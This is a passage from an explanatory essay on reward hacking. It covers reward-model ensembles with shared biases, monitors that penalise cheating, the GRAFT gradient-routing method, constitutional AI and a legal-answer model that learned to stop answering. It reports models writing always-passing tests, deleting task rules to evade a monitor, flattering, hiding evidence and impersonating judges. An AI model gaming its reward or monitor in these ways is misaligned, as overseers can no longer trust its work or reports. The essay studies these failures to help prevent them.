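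Quantilising is harder to apply when a learner has to carry out long plans. If a robot can enter its own rating of 10 in a thousand slightly different ways, most of the top-rated plans may be versions of the same trick, and choosing among them at random won't help. Everitt and colleagues describe a version that chooses among plans whose reward comes from different states, but say it needs too much data and computation for practical use. Quantilising each step separately is easier but much less safe. If a robot makes ten decisions, each time picking at random from the top half of its options, a harmful sequence can be up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as if it had picked from all of them.

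### Several judges with the same bias

Developers can try to make the measure more accurate instead of optimising less. One method is to train several reward models on different samples of comparisons and average their scores, or use the lowest. An answer that one model scores too highly by chance is then less likely to get a high reward.

Averaging doesn't remove mistakes the models share. Suppose half the variance of the error in the 1,000 dinner ratings comes from a bias that every model shares. With one model, the winning plan is worth 2.29 on average. Averaging five models raises this to 2.56, but adding more models can't raise it above 2.65. If the errors were independent, averaging five models would raise it to 2.96.

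Real reward models share biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues examined five strong reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards answers in a particular position. If five models all prefer confident answers, they will all score a confident mistake highly, and a developer who treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy will be misled.

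Fresh ratings during training correct a different weakness, as the Pong experiment suggested, because they train the reward model on the policy's current behavior. But a rater who can't see the broken vase would still give the tidy room a 9. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share the same blind spots.

Raters can notice more if another model helps them. Leike and colleagues suggested in 2018 that people could train assistants to help them evaluate work they couldn't judge alone. A helper might run a program, look up a reference or search the rubbish for broken china that the rated model has hidden. Few owners would have the patience to search often enough to deter the model from hiding the pieces, but a helper that doesn't tire might. However, the helper has to look in the right places and report honestly what it finds. If it was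 also trained on the owner's ratings, it may have learned to reassure her instead.

### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

Developers often use a helper of this kind as an automatic monitor, which reads a model's work during training and reduces the reward when it detects cheating. The model can then earn more by cheating in ways that the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, October 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, describes research on this problem, mostly by members of the training programme MATS.

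*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, the accompanying paper by Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes an open model with 8 billion parameters that had to combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. The model wrote its answer as a short program, wrote a test for that program, and earned the full reward if the program passed. It could cheat by writing a test that always passed, by removing the rule that it could use each number only once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor could detect only the first of these.

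Without a monitor, the model used the first trick in most attempts. When the researchers penalised this trick, the model completely stopped using it but learned to remove the rule in about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

GRAFT, the researchers' alternative, doesn't change the reward but controls which parameters learn from it. They add two sets of artificial neurons to the model. When the monitor flags an attempt, only the first set learns from it. Both sets learn from all other attempts. The researchers also train the model on programming tasks where it can't cheat, with the first set switched off. At the end, they delete the first set.

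Before the deletion, the model used the always-passing test in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it hardly ever cheated in any way, and on a version of the task where cheating was impossible, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers let both sets of neurons learn from every attempt, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after the deletion, so deleting a set wasn't enough by itself.

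Turner is one of the researchers, and the method fits his picture of reward as a chisel. The method is promising because it uses an imperfect monitor without rewarding the model for evading it. Hu and colleagues stress that they used small models and simple monitors. The monitor also has to detect some of the cheating. If neither the monitor nor anyone else identifies flattery as a fault, no attempt gets flagged and both sets of neurons learn to flatter.

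### Written principles and automatic checks

Developers can also rely less on people's immediate reactions by writing down principles, such as "be honest about mistakes", and having a language model choose which of two answers follows them better. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 and called it constitutional AI. Applying written principles costs less than employing a large team of raters, and anyone can read and criticise them. Developers can also use the principles to instruct the model to ignore things that raters tend to like, such as flattery.

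But the learner still gets its reward from the judge's verdict. A robot that hides the vase and submits a detailed, apologetic report about a slightly late dinner could seem to follow the principle perfectly. Hu and colleagues mention earlier cases in which models learned to cheat too subtly for a judge to notice, or tricked the judge by impersonating it.

Automatic checks remove the judge's opinion. A persuasive explanation can't make a program accept a wrong sum, so checkable tasks are a good way to train models in mathematics and programming. But the check covers only what its designers could specify. Wang and colleagues give the example of a checker that tests only the final answer, so a sound proof and a fabricated argument get the same score. Training can then reward lucky guesses and invented reasoning.

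Some automatic rewards don't check whether an answer is right. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions. A program rewarded the model for citations, legal jargon and length, which are easy to count and make an answer look expert. The program gave no reward for correctness or for answering the question at all.

| | Before training | After training |
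|---|---|---|
| Gave a yes-or-no answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all 320 questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and prove that never answering is an optimal response to such a reward. They acknowledge that the token limit could also explain the result. The model could write at most 256 tokens and was instructed to put its answer last, but the reward favoured responses too long to fit. By the end of training it used all 256 tokens, so the limit may have cut off the answer. Letting the trained model write more would show whether it had learned to avoid answering. The higher accuracy in the third row is weak evidence that the model retained its legal knowledge, because it is based on only about 35 answers.

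Either way, the reward rose while the model became nearly useless. A reward for correct answers would remove most of the incentive to leave them out, but it would still not ensure sound legal reasoning. An additional check on the citations would have to include looking up the cases in a legal database to see whether they exist. Sahoo and Shenk ran a program that tested whether citations had a plausible form, and every case name it extracted from the trained model's answers passed.

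### Narrower systems

The economist Daron Acemoglu recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains such as legal work. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu (2026) blames the summer's security breaches by AI agents on training that relentlessly pursues user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark scores. He also objects to retraining an entire general model for each new skill. He suspects that every round fits the model too closely to some metric and distorts its behaviour elsewhere, though he concedes nobody can be sure.

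A narrow domain makes several of the earlier problems easier, as it did for the program that only plays chess. Designers are also more likely to anticipate the tricks a learner might find there.

But simple metrics can be easy to game. Sahoo and Shenk's model worked in a single domain, and its reward simply counted three features. Even in a narrow domain such as law, good advice has to be correct, relevant and honest about doubt, which no simple count can measure. Acemoglu's two recommendations therefore work best together, in domains where people can check the result they actually want.

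Tying the reward to a narrow metric limits what a machine can do. A dishwashing robot rewarded by a sensor that detects dirt on plates would gain little reward by flattering anyone, but it couldn't cook dinner, order supplies or notice that its owner was ill. The owner would need a separate machine for each job, each with its own tested metric. For jobs such as giving advice, the reward would still have to depend on whether she liked the answer.
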